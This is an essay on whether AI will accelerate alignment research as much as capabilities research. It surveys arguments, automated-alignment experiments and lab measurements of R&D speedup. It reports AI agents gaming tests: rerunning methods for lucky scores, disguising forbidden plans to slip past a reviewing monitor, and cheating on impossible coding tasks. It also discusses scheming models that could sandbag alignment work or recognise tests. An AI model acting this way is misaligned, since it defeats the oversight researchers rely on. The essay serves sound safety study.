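The author spent about a week on the study and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The method doesn't account for how easily many workers can share the work, where research has to wait for people, what partial automation would do, or whether some problems will get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If a general improvement in AI sped up all ten areas at nearly the same time, their order would matter much less.

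Ben West, who works on data generation, suggested also considering whether a field can use large amounts of mediocre work. Control researchers can learn from many examples of an AI slipping a security flaw into code, even if the flaws would fool only an amateur. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training are much less useful. The author agreed that this would help control research, tests for dangerous capabilities and data generation, but didn't add the factor to the model.

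Another commenter argued that feedback in capabilities research will get worse as AI improves. Developers can now learn a lot about a model by giving it tasks that take minutes or hours. Once models do well at most tasks that take a week, developers will need either much longer tests or a quicker substitute for them. Pre-training researchers already have a substitute, because they can measure how well a model predicts text. Efficiency researchers don't need one, since they try to get the same ability at lower cost. The problem would affect the other three areas.

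Safety researchers can't safely give an AI enough power to take over, so they already have to use substitutes. The commenter thought many of these substitutes involve shorter tasks, so longer AI tasks would slow safety research less. The commenter first presented this as an objection to the scores for task length, then decided it belonged under feedback.

The same commenter wanted to treat scheming as two separate cases. If the AIs aren't scheming, alignment research might speed up about as much as capabilities research, and if they are, capabilities research will probably pull ahead. The author agreed that a better model would separate the cases. The author had already halved the weight on scheming to reflect this uncertainty, and found that removing the factor didn't change the conclusion.

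Together, the two objections could remove most of the gap. If the feedback scores in the three affected capabilities areas fell to the safety average, the gap would halve to 0.62 points. Dropping the scheming factor as well would reduce it to 0.29, and modest changes to the other scores could then put safety ahead.

Ratings like these can show which assumptions lead to which ranking, but they can't supply a speedup ratio. Dividing 5.21 by 6.45 gives 0.81, but nobody has checked how a point on the scale relates to the speed of research. The safety average also weights every area equally. If most of the required alignment work is theory, the relevant score is closer to 4, and if good control methods would be enough, it is closer to 6. The scores from the three AI systems are also less independent than they seem, because the systems probably learned from many of the same texts.

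### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith makes a more detailed argument about feedback in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He divides research into three kinds by how people can check it.

"Number-go-up" research has a clear numerical measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Developers can train AI directly on that measure, so this research should speed up most easily. "Normal science" covers fields such as biology and physics, where people judge a claim by whether it fits the evidence and predicts correctly. It also includes mathematics, because people are good at checking proofs. Judging such work takes more skill than reading a score, but people have done it well, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it.

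In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can only judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it. They still disagree about many of these questions after long debate, so the feedback they can give an AI is much less reliable.

The categories depend on how people can check a result, not on how much thought it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

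Capabilities research has many tasks that involve improving a numerical score, and some normal science. Alignment research has a few numerical measures, such as how often a model cheats on a task, and a lot of normal science. For example, researchers might induce a model to fake good behaviour and then study what makes it stop. But alignment also includes conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for and whether a set of test results shows that a system is safe.

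Alignment experiments have some advantages over experiments in other sciences. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model, and they can run experiments at computer speed instead of waiting for cells to grow, as biologists often must. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. This could change if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce schemers, because researchers might then have to train many large models in different ways to learn how to prevent this.

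A small amount of conceptual work could slow the whole field. Suppose alignment work is 70% experiments and 30% conceptual research, and people can't reduce either share. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast and the conceptual work twice as fast, alignment research goes only about 4.5 times as fast. If capabilities research goes ten times as fast, the ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup is about 0.45.

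Carlsmith mainly hopes that automated experiments would help people automate the conceptual work too. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities could reach the same results with the AI's help. Methods that passed many such tests might also help people judge arguments about alignment. If these methods raised the speedup in conceptual work from 2 times to 5 times, alignment research overall would go about 7.7 times as fast.

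Companies also want AI to do biology, business strategy and other work that is hard to score, so they have a strong reason to improve their evaluation methods. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* likewise argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields, although it accepts that capabilities research might be much easier to automate.

Carlsmith thinks this reassurance has limits. Companies might automate capabilities research first and get to biology only when little time remains, or when their systems are much more likely to scheme. Developers can also retry a training run ruined by an AI's bad advice, but they might not get a second chance after a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe. And if the AI is scheming, it could deliberately do worse work on alignment than on other subjects, so its success on those subjects would be little evidence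 that its alignment work is good.

One commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that people can ultimately measure capabilities by the money AI earns, or by how many chips and how much electricity it helps to produce, but have to judge alignment with their own fallible reasoning. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, however much work goes into automating alignment research. Carlsmith replied that he thought this was very possible.

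Another commenter doubted that experiments provide such good feedback even in normal science. Two ways of measuring how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers gave about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter said that one of the experiments wasn't measuring what the researchers thought it was, and that repeating it would never have revealed this. If an AI points out such a mistake, people can usually check the claim, but they can't check a report that nothing is missing.

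Carlsmith answered that developers face a similar problem when they ask an AI to suggest a better design for a model, because they can't tell which good ideas it has missed. As long as the AI isn't scheming, this problem should slow both kinds of research, so the commenter's argument is a better reason to expect small speedups in general than to expect a low ratio.

### When more research makes the answer worse

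Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that could make alignment research look much faster than it is. In the relay of AI agents introduced earlier, each generation helps produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge its work.

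In many sciences, later evidence corrects mistakes. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory undermined it. But if an alignment team's assessment is too optimistic, the company may put a misaligned AI to work before anyone finds the error.

An AI can produce a bad assessment without scheming. When developers train it on people's approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. It may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. In one example, an AI names the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. When AI produces far more research, reviewers also have less time for each piece.

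Even if every study is sound, people or AI agents may combine them badly. Suppose a developer thinks an agent is equally likely to be scheming or not. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they raise the probability that it isn't scheming to 99.9%. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would raise the probability only to 67%. A developer who treated them as independent would then estimate the risk of scheming at about one in a thousand instead of one in three.

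Faster research makes this worse. If an AI wrote 100 such papers instead of ten, the developer would be almost certain, but the evidence would still justify only 67% confidence. AI-written research is especially likely to have this flaw because copies of the same AI share their training and therefore many of their blind spots.

The alignment speedup should therefore measure how much faster researchers gain justified confidence about which systems are safe, not just how much research AI produces. In the example, the developer learns nothing new from ten times as many papers. If AI produced ten times as much work but people could properly check only twice as much as before, and they had no other reason to trust the rest, the speedup would be closer to 2 than to 10.

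Capabilities researchers face less of this problem, because a method that doesn't work usually shows up in poor test scores or higher costs. Comparing the output of the two fields therefore tends to make the speedup ratio look too high. A developer might also believe it had finished the required alignment work when much of that work was wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, and human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Reviewers can still catch many of the errors that current models make, such as Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat in 45% of cases on impossible coding tasks. The two leading remedies are to train AI on easier tasks in the hope that its skill carries over, and to split hard judgements into parts that people can check, but both have unsolved problems. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into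 a few new studies that people could examine closely. People would then have less to review, but they would have to trust the AI to keep what mattered.

### The case for a higher alignment speedup

Some researchers expect alignment research to gain more from AI than capabilities research does. Their simplest argument is that AI adds much more labour than computing power, and alignment research can make better use of labour alone. Safety researchers can also use every improvement that capabilities researchers make. When a company builds an AI that writes better code or reasons more reliably, its safety team can use that AI without having to develop it.

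Alignment researchers may also lose a disadvantage as AI approaches the abilities they worry about, because they will have more realistic systems to study. Today they often have to prepare for dangers that existing systems don't yet show, while capabilities researchers can try to improve those systems directly.

Scheming may be an exception, because a scheming AI tries to hide what researchers are looking for. Supporters of the optimistic view reply that much useful work doesn't require a real schemer. For example, researchers can test control methods on a model they have told to misbehave, or study how models work internally. It is unclear how much of this work would reduce the danger from an AI that was scheming on its own initiative.

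One defender of automated safety research imagined AIs that do 3 million years of expert work per year and think 50 times as fast as people. If a company devoted 20% of its resources to having them work on alignment, they would do as much work in two months as 10,000 top experts do in about eight years. This suggests that safety research could get a great deal done even while capabilities research received four times the resources.

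But the example assumes that the AIs are already trustworthy enough to try hard on work nobody can check. The AIs would also make much less progress if alignment research needed a lot of computing power, or if capabilities advanced so fast that they had only a few weeks. The defender acknowledged both limits, and guessed that AIs at this level would have roughly a 40% chance of scheming if developers made no special effort to prevent it.

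### Whether safety research feeds itself

A critic in the same discussion rejected Carlsmith's idea of a safety feedback loop that could compete with the capabilities loop. The critic argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, and that better AI will probably increase that disadvantage. The critic saw no reason to think that AI would be as useful for safety as for capabilities, or that safety required less work. Only something like a halt or a pause seemed likely to the critic to give safety research the advantage.

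The capabilities loop produces its own stronger systems, but the safety loop depends on capabilities researchers for them and would eventually stop without new ones.

However, safety research can still build on itself to some extent. If automated experiments led to better ways of checking conceptual work, people could safely give AI more of that work, and some of it might improve the checking further. During a pause, this process could continue as long as researchers kept finding ways to get more reliable work from the same systems. The process can't begin until people have an AI whose first results they can trust, and the defender and the critic disagree most about this starting point. The critic thought assuming well-aligned AIs at the start left out the hardest part of the problem.

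### Improving the abilities alignment needs most

If AI is likely to help capabilities research more than alignment research, developers could try to change this by improving the abilities that alignment research needs. One is conceptual research, though Greenblatt and Larsen would train AI for this only with care. The rating study also suggests forecasting and working out how an AI system might cause harm. Another proposal is to make AI better at strategy, so that it might recognise when further progress was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause.

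Opponents argue that the same AI weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. AI that reasons well without clear feedback would help alignment researchers, but it would also help capabilities researchers choose better experiments. Narrow improvements can also carry over to other skills. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their mathematics, and instructing models to think step by step helped lead to a generation of stronger reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as negotiating a pause.

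Suppose the extra training raised the alignment speedup from 3 to 4.5 and the capabilities speedup from 4 to 5. The ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup would improve from 0.75 to 0.9. A window that would last a year without the speedups would yield nearly 11 months' worth of alignment work instead of nine, but it would last only 2.4 months instead of three.

The training might also lower both limits of the window. AI that became good at conceptual research sooner would reach the usefulness threshold at a lower level of general ability. But strategic reasoning also helps with scheming, so the scheming threshold might fall too.

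Opponents also doubt that ability will be the main obstacle. Companies will probably improve general reasoning anyway, because customers will pay for it. Companies have less reason to make sure an AI is honest in work that nobody can check. If developers can't trust the AI, making it a better philosopher doesn't help them much and may make its mistakes more persuasive. On this view, safety researchers should work directly on making AI trustworthy, for example by preventing models from recognising tests.

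Some measures would help alignment research without giving AI new abilities. The rating study suggests that safety researchers prepare detailed research proposals, publish their failed experiments and build software that lets new models start work quickly. They could also give vague problems clear measures of success, although an AI might then learn to improve the measure without solving the problem.

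The author also proposes that companies reserve each new model for safety research during its first month, which is about twice as long as the wait Anthropic has since adopted. If a company finished a new model every three months, its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one a third of the time.

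## Experiments with automated alignment research

The rating study and the arguments around it could only predict how much AI would help alignment researchers. In 2026, several teams gave AI agents real research problems and examined the results. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic posed the question behind much of this work: AI models already help build their successors, but can they help alignment researchers as much?

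To calculate a speedup, we need to know how long people take to reach a result without AI and how long they take to reach an equally good one with it. None of the experiments below recorded both times for both alignment and capabilities research. Most measured the quality of the AI's results, and some also reported the cost.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Some alignment failures already have public tests, so an agent can quickly check whether a fix works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten failures out of small, openly available models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document),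 power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. The rules barred them from training on test questions or imitating a stronger model's answers, and another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this.

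Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a test has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, so a method had to work on all of them. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

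According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure. The original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

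The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Such failures have good tests and a large research literature, neither of which would exist for a danger that nobody has studied yet. The agents relied heavily on the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research in a single trial, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

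*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced another agent that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. Zhang et al. measured how often the trained models still misbehaved, which again shows how well the fix worked but not how much research time it saved.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to design a method, which the study team then implemented and scored in the same way.

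The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human idea, but they had an easier target on three failures, where no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, they took an average of 8.6 hours.

The eight hours and the 8.6 hours don't measure the same work, so their ratio doesn't show that a team of agents is slightly slower than one person. The people had to hand in their ideas without testing them, while the agents got a score after every attempt and could improve on it. The agents' final result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its advantage is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising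 methods, and people refine what the agents find.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the human figure is an average over all their proposals, while the agents' figure counts only the best method from each run. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

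The experiment provides better evidence about cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 8.6 hours would cost about $170, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training and testing. Cheap labour lets a safety team try many more methods, but how much this speeds up alignment research depends on how many of those methods are useful.

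Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to suggest a research direction. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that waiting for human ideas may not slow work on problems of this kind much, although both groups had read the same survey of human research.

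### A weaker model training a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of one step in the relay of AI agents described earlier. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods.

In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more data-efficient than its usual alignment procedure. Anthropic doesn't say how long its staff took to develop the usual procedure, so we can't calculate how much faster the automated research was.

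The 65% also comes from the same simulated conversations that Sonnet 5 used to choose its data, and it covers only the ten failures. More importantly for the relay, a scheming model could also score well if it recognised the conversations as tests.

Chen and colleagues worry that this kind of progress will slow down as the failures get harder. Their agents could try so many methods because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore think that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

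### Good scores that didn't carry over

A method can also score well in an experiment but do little for a real product. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

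Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

The winning method came from a task in which the models judged which of two chat responses was better. On other tasks, it scored 0.94 for checking mathematics but only 0.47 for checking code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't get a good enough signal from the larger model and that a better attempt might succeed. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features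 of the particular data and models used in the experiments.

Failures like this reduce the alignment speedup. If agents produce promising methods ten times as fast as people, but their methods are a third as likely to work in a real product, useful methods arrive only 3.3 times as fast, and people have to spend more time identifying them.

Wen and colleagues also found that their agents improved faster and reached higher scores when each began with a different research direction. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and saw no such benefit from different research directions from humans. That could mean newer agents need less guidance, or just that the tasks were different.

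Agents in both projects sometimes cheated. In the weak-teacher experiment, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which let them label answers without learning anything from the teacher. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

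Another copy of Opus 4.8 monitored the agents for cheating. The agents tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning, which made cheating easier to detect, but Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal them. If developers had to replace this monitor with human reviewers, they would lose much of the speed they had gained.

### Research questions without a score

In each of these alignment tasks, the agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems with no such number. They took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how language models represent different personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data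 unlike the data it was trained on.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their work.

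The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from help with a bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, often after small or weak tests. It spent the remaining 110 hours or so on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One grader called this conclusion "a huge leap".

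The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never started over with a new idea. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more AI labour of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

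Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the agents did better at engineering than the team's collaborators predicted. The team had surveyed twelve of them before sharing any results, and nearly all who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models, which may also have better judgement.

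The persona question is closer to alignment research, and its paper scored one point higher. But with only one paper of each kind and different graders, the difference can't show which kind of research AI does better.

The graders could see what was wrong with both papers, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about hidden errors. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well prepared to spot mistakes. If developers gave an AI an alignment question that nobody had worked on, they wouldn't have graders like these.

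### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a capabilities research test that the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

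The 52 describes how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude took, or how long a person would need to match its result. It also warns that the number depends on how inefficient the original code was, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers at AI companies have probably removed much of the waste from the code they use for their largest models.

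Faster code also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If Claude could make all of a company's experiments run 52 times as fast, the effect would resemble having 52 times as much computing power. Research would then go about seven times as fast, using Gan's exponent of one half. People would still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results meant. The comparison between models is more informative because both models faced the same task, and it shows very rapid improvement at this kind of work.

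Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 cases where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

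Poor judgement could slow capabilities research as well as alignment research. But Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, capabilities research can speed up a great deal without much better judgement. Alignment research would then fall behind to the extent that it depends on open-ended questions like those in the Kirgis study. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

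### Why there is still no speedup ratio

None of these experiments gives a ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup, because each lacks at least one of the times needed to calculate even a single speedup.

| Task | What people did | What AI did | Missing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing known alignment failures | Designed one untested method in up to 8 hours | Beat the best human method in 6.4 hours on average | How long people would take if they could test and revise |
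| Training with a weak teacher | Reached 0.23 in 7 days | Reached 0.97 within 5 days | How long people would take to reach 0.97 |
| Answering unpublished research questions | Wrote the original papers over several months | Wrote papers in 6 days that the graders rejected | How long AI would take to write an acceptable paper |
| Speeding up training code | Would make it 4 times as fast in 4 to 8 hours | Made it 52 times as fast | How long AI would take to make it 4 times as fast |

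The agents' score with the weak teacher was 4.2 times the human score, and Claude's improvement to the training code was 13 times the human one. The ratio of these figures, about 0.32, doesn't show how fast either alignment or capabilities research advances, because the first figure compares test scores and the second compares how fast code runs.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* said in March that it was unclear whether AI had raised productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams. It proposes testing AI on both safety and capabilities tasks, and running randomised trials that compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Suppose a safety task and a capabilities task each took researchers 40 hours without AI. If they took 10 and 8 hours with AI, the labour speedups would be 4 and 5, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 0.8. Surveys of staff in different teams would be cheaper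 but less objective.

Part of such an experiment already exists. In PostTrainBench, one of the tests that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents have a fixed time to train small language models to answer questions better. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a similar task, but with safety as the goal instead of capability. Researchers could run the same agents on both tasks with the same models and time limits, and give human researchers the same chance to test and revise their methods.

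The choice of tasks would still affect the answer. Most existing tests of AI research cover software engineering, and safety tasks with a clear score are the easiest to add. A trial that used only those would probably overestimate the ratio, because it would leave out the alignment work that people find hardest to check.

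## What AI developers measure of their own acceleration

Experiments show what AI agents can do on research tasks chosen for them, but neither these experiments nor public tests of AI models can show how fast AI development as a whole is moving. As Anthropic points out, that evidence has to come from inside the companies. The best estimate so far is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the difference. No developer appears to have published a comparable figure for alignment research.

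### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The estimate appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

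To estimate how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

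To get a speedup from such an index, analysts fit one line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. The result depends heavily on the date chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two of Anthropic's earlier estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speedup of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a speedup of 4.28. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from the unusually strong Mythos Preview, so a single jump dominated the second result. METR had several more months of data, but its estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

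When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

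The capabilities speedup, c, should count only the acceleration that comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If models improve 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then c is about 1.7. The same calculation for METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6. c may be somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help from AI during METR's comparison period.

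If AI made capabilities research 1.7 times as fast, a window that would otherwise last a year would last seven months. Alignment research would also have to go 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI to get a year of work done in that time. The window would last nearly ten months at a speedup of 1.2 and less than five at 2.6.

The speedup surprised some of the people who follow AI research most closely. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The index may still be a poor guide to how soon the window opens, since the usefulness threshold depends partly on conceptual research, which nobody can score quickly.

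### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR uses a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, so its figure of 1.9 isn't enough on its own to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

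In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's best guess was slightly under 2x, and it suspected that the true figure was lower but considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

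METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates were also close to a twofold speedup, but the company didn't claim to have reached it. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report that accompanies a new model) put the speedup at 1.5 or more, thezvi writes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the public models alone would have shown a slower acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

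A test like this works badly when the measurement is so uncertain. Anthropic could see much the same data whether its speedup was 1.6 or 2.7. Waiting for a clearer result is also a problem, because analysts need several new models to measure a change in the trend. If confirming a doubling of the pace took six months, capabilities would meanwhile advance as much as they used to in a year, which might span the whole window.

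### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also measures how much of the work its AI does. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

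By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index by having its own models rate internal documents and Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic believes other developers could build the same index from their own records and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

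The share of the work that Claude leads grew more than 26-fold in six months, while the pace of progress roughly doubled over a year. The difference may be partly because the scale divides work into levels. If a new model needs slightly less direction, many tasks can move from AL3 to AL4 at once, even though each takes people only a little less time than before.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks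 as flat.

Other evidence also shows gaps in what OpenAI's systems can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Even if an AI intern never failed, its record would not show how much faster OpenAI's models were improving.

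### Why automating most of the work may add little speed

If AI did 26% of a company's research work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time needed for another 64%, leaving 10% unchanged, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast. Progress would speed up less than that, because experiments and large training runs would still wait for computing power.

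In an extreme case, AI could do almost all the research work while one human activity, such as choosing the direction of research, still limits the pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that the figures would then show a high level of automation without much acceleration. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress while barely raising the measured level of automation. A small speedup today is therefore weak evidence that the next increase in automation will also have a small effect.

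Four measurements from Anthropic show how far apart the numbers for one company can be.

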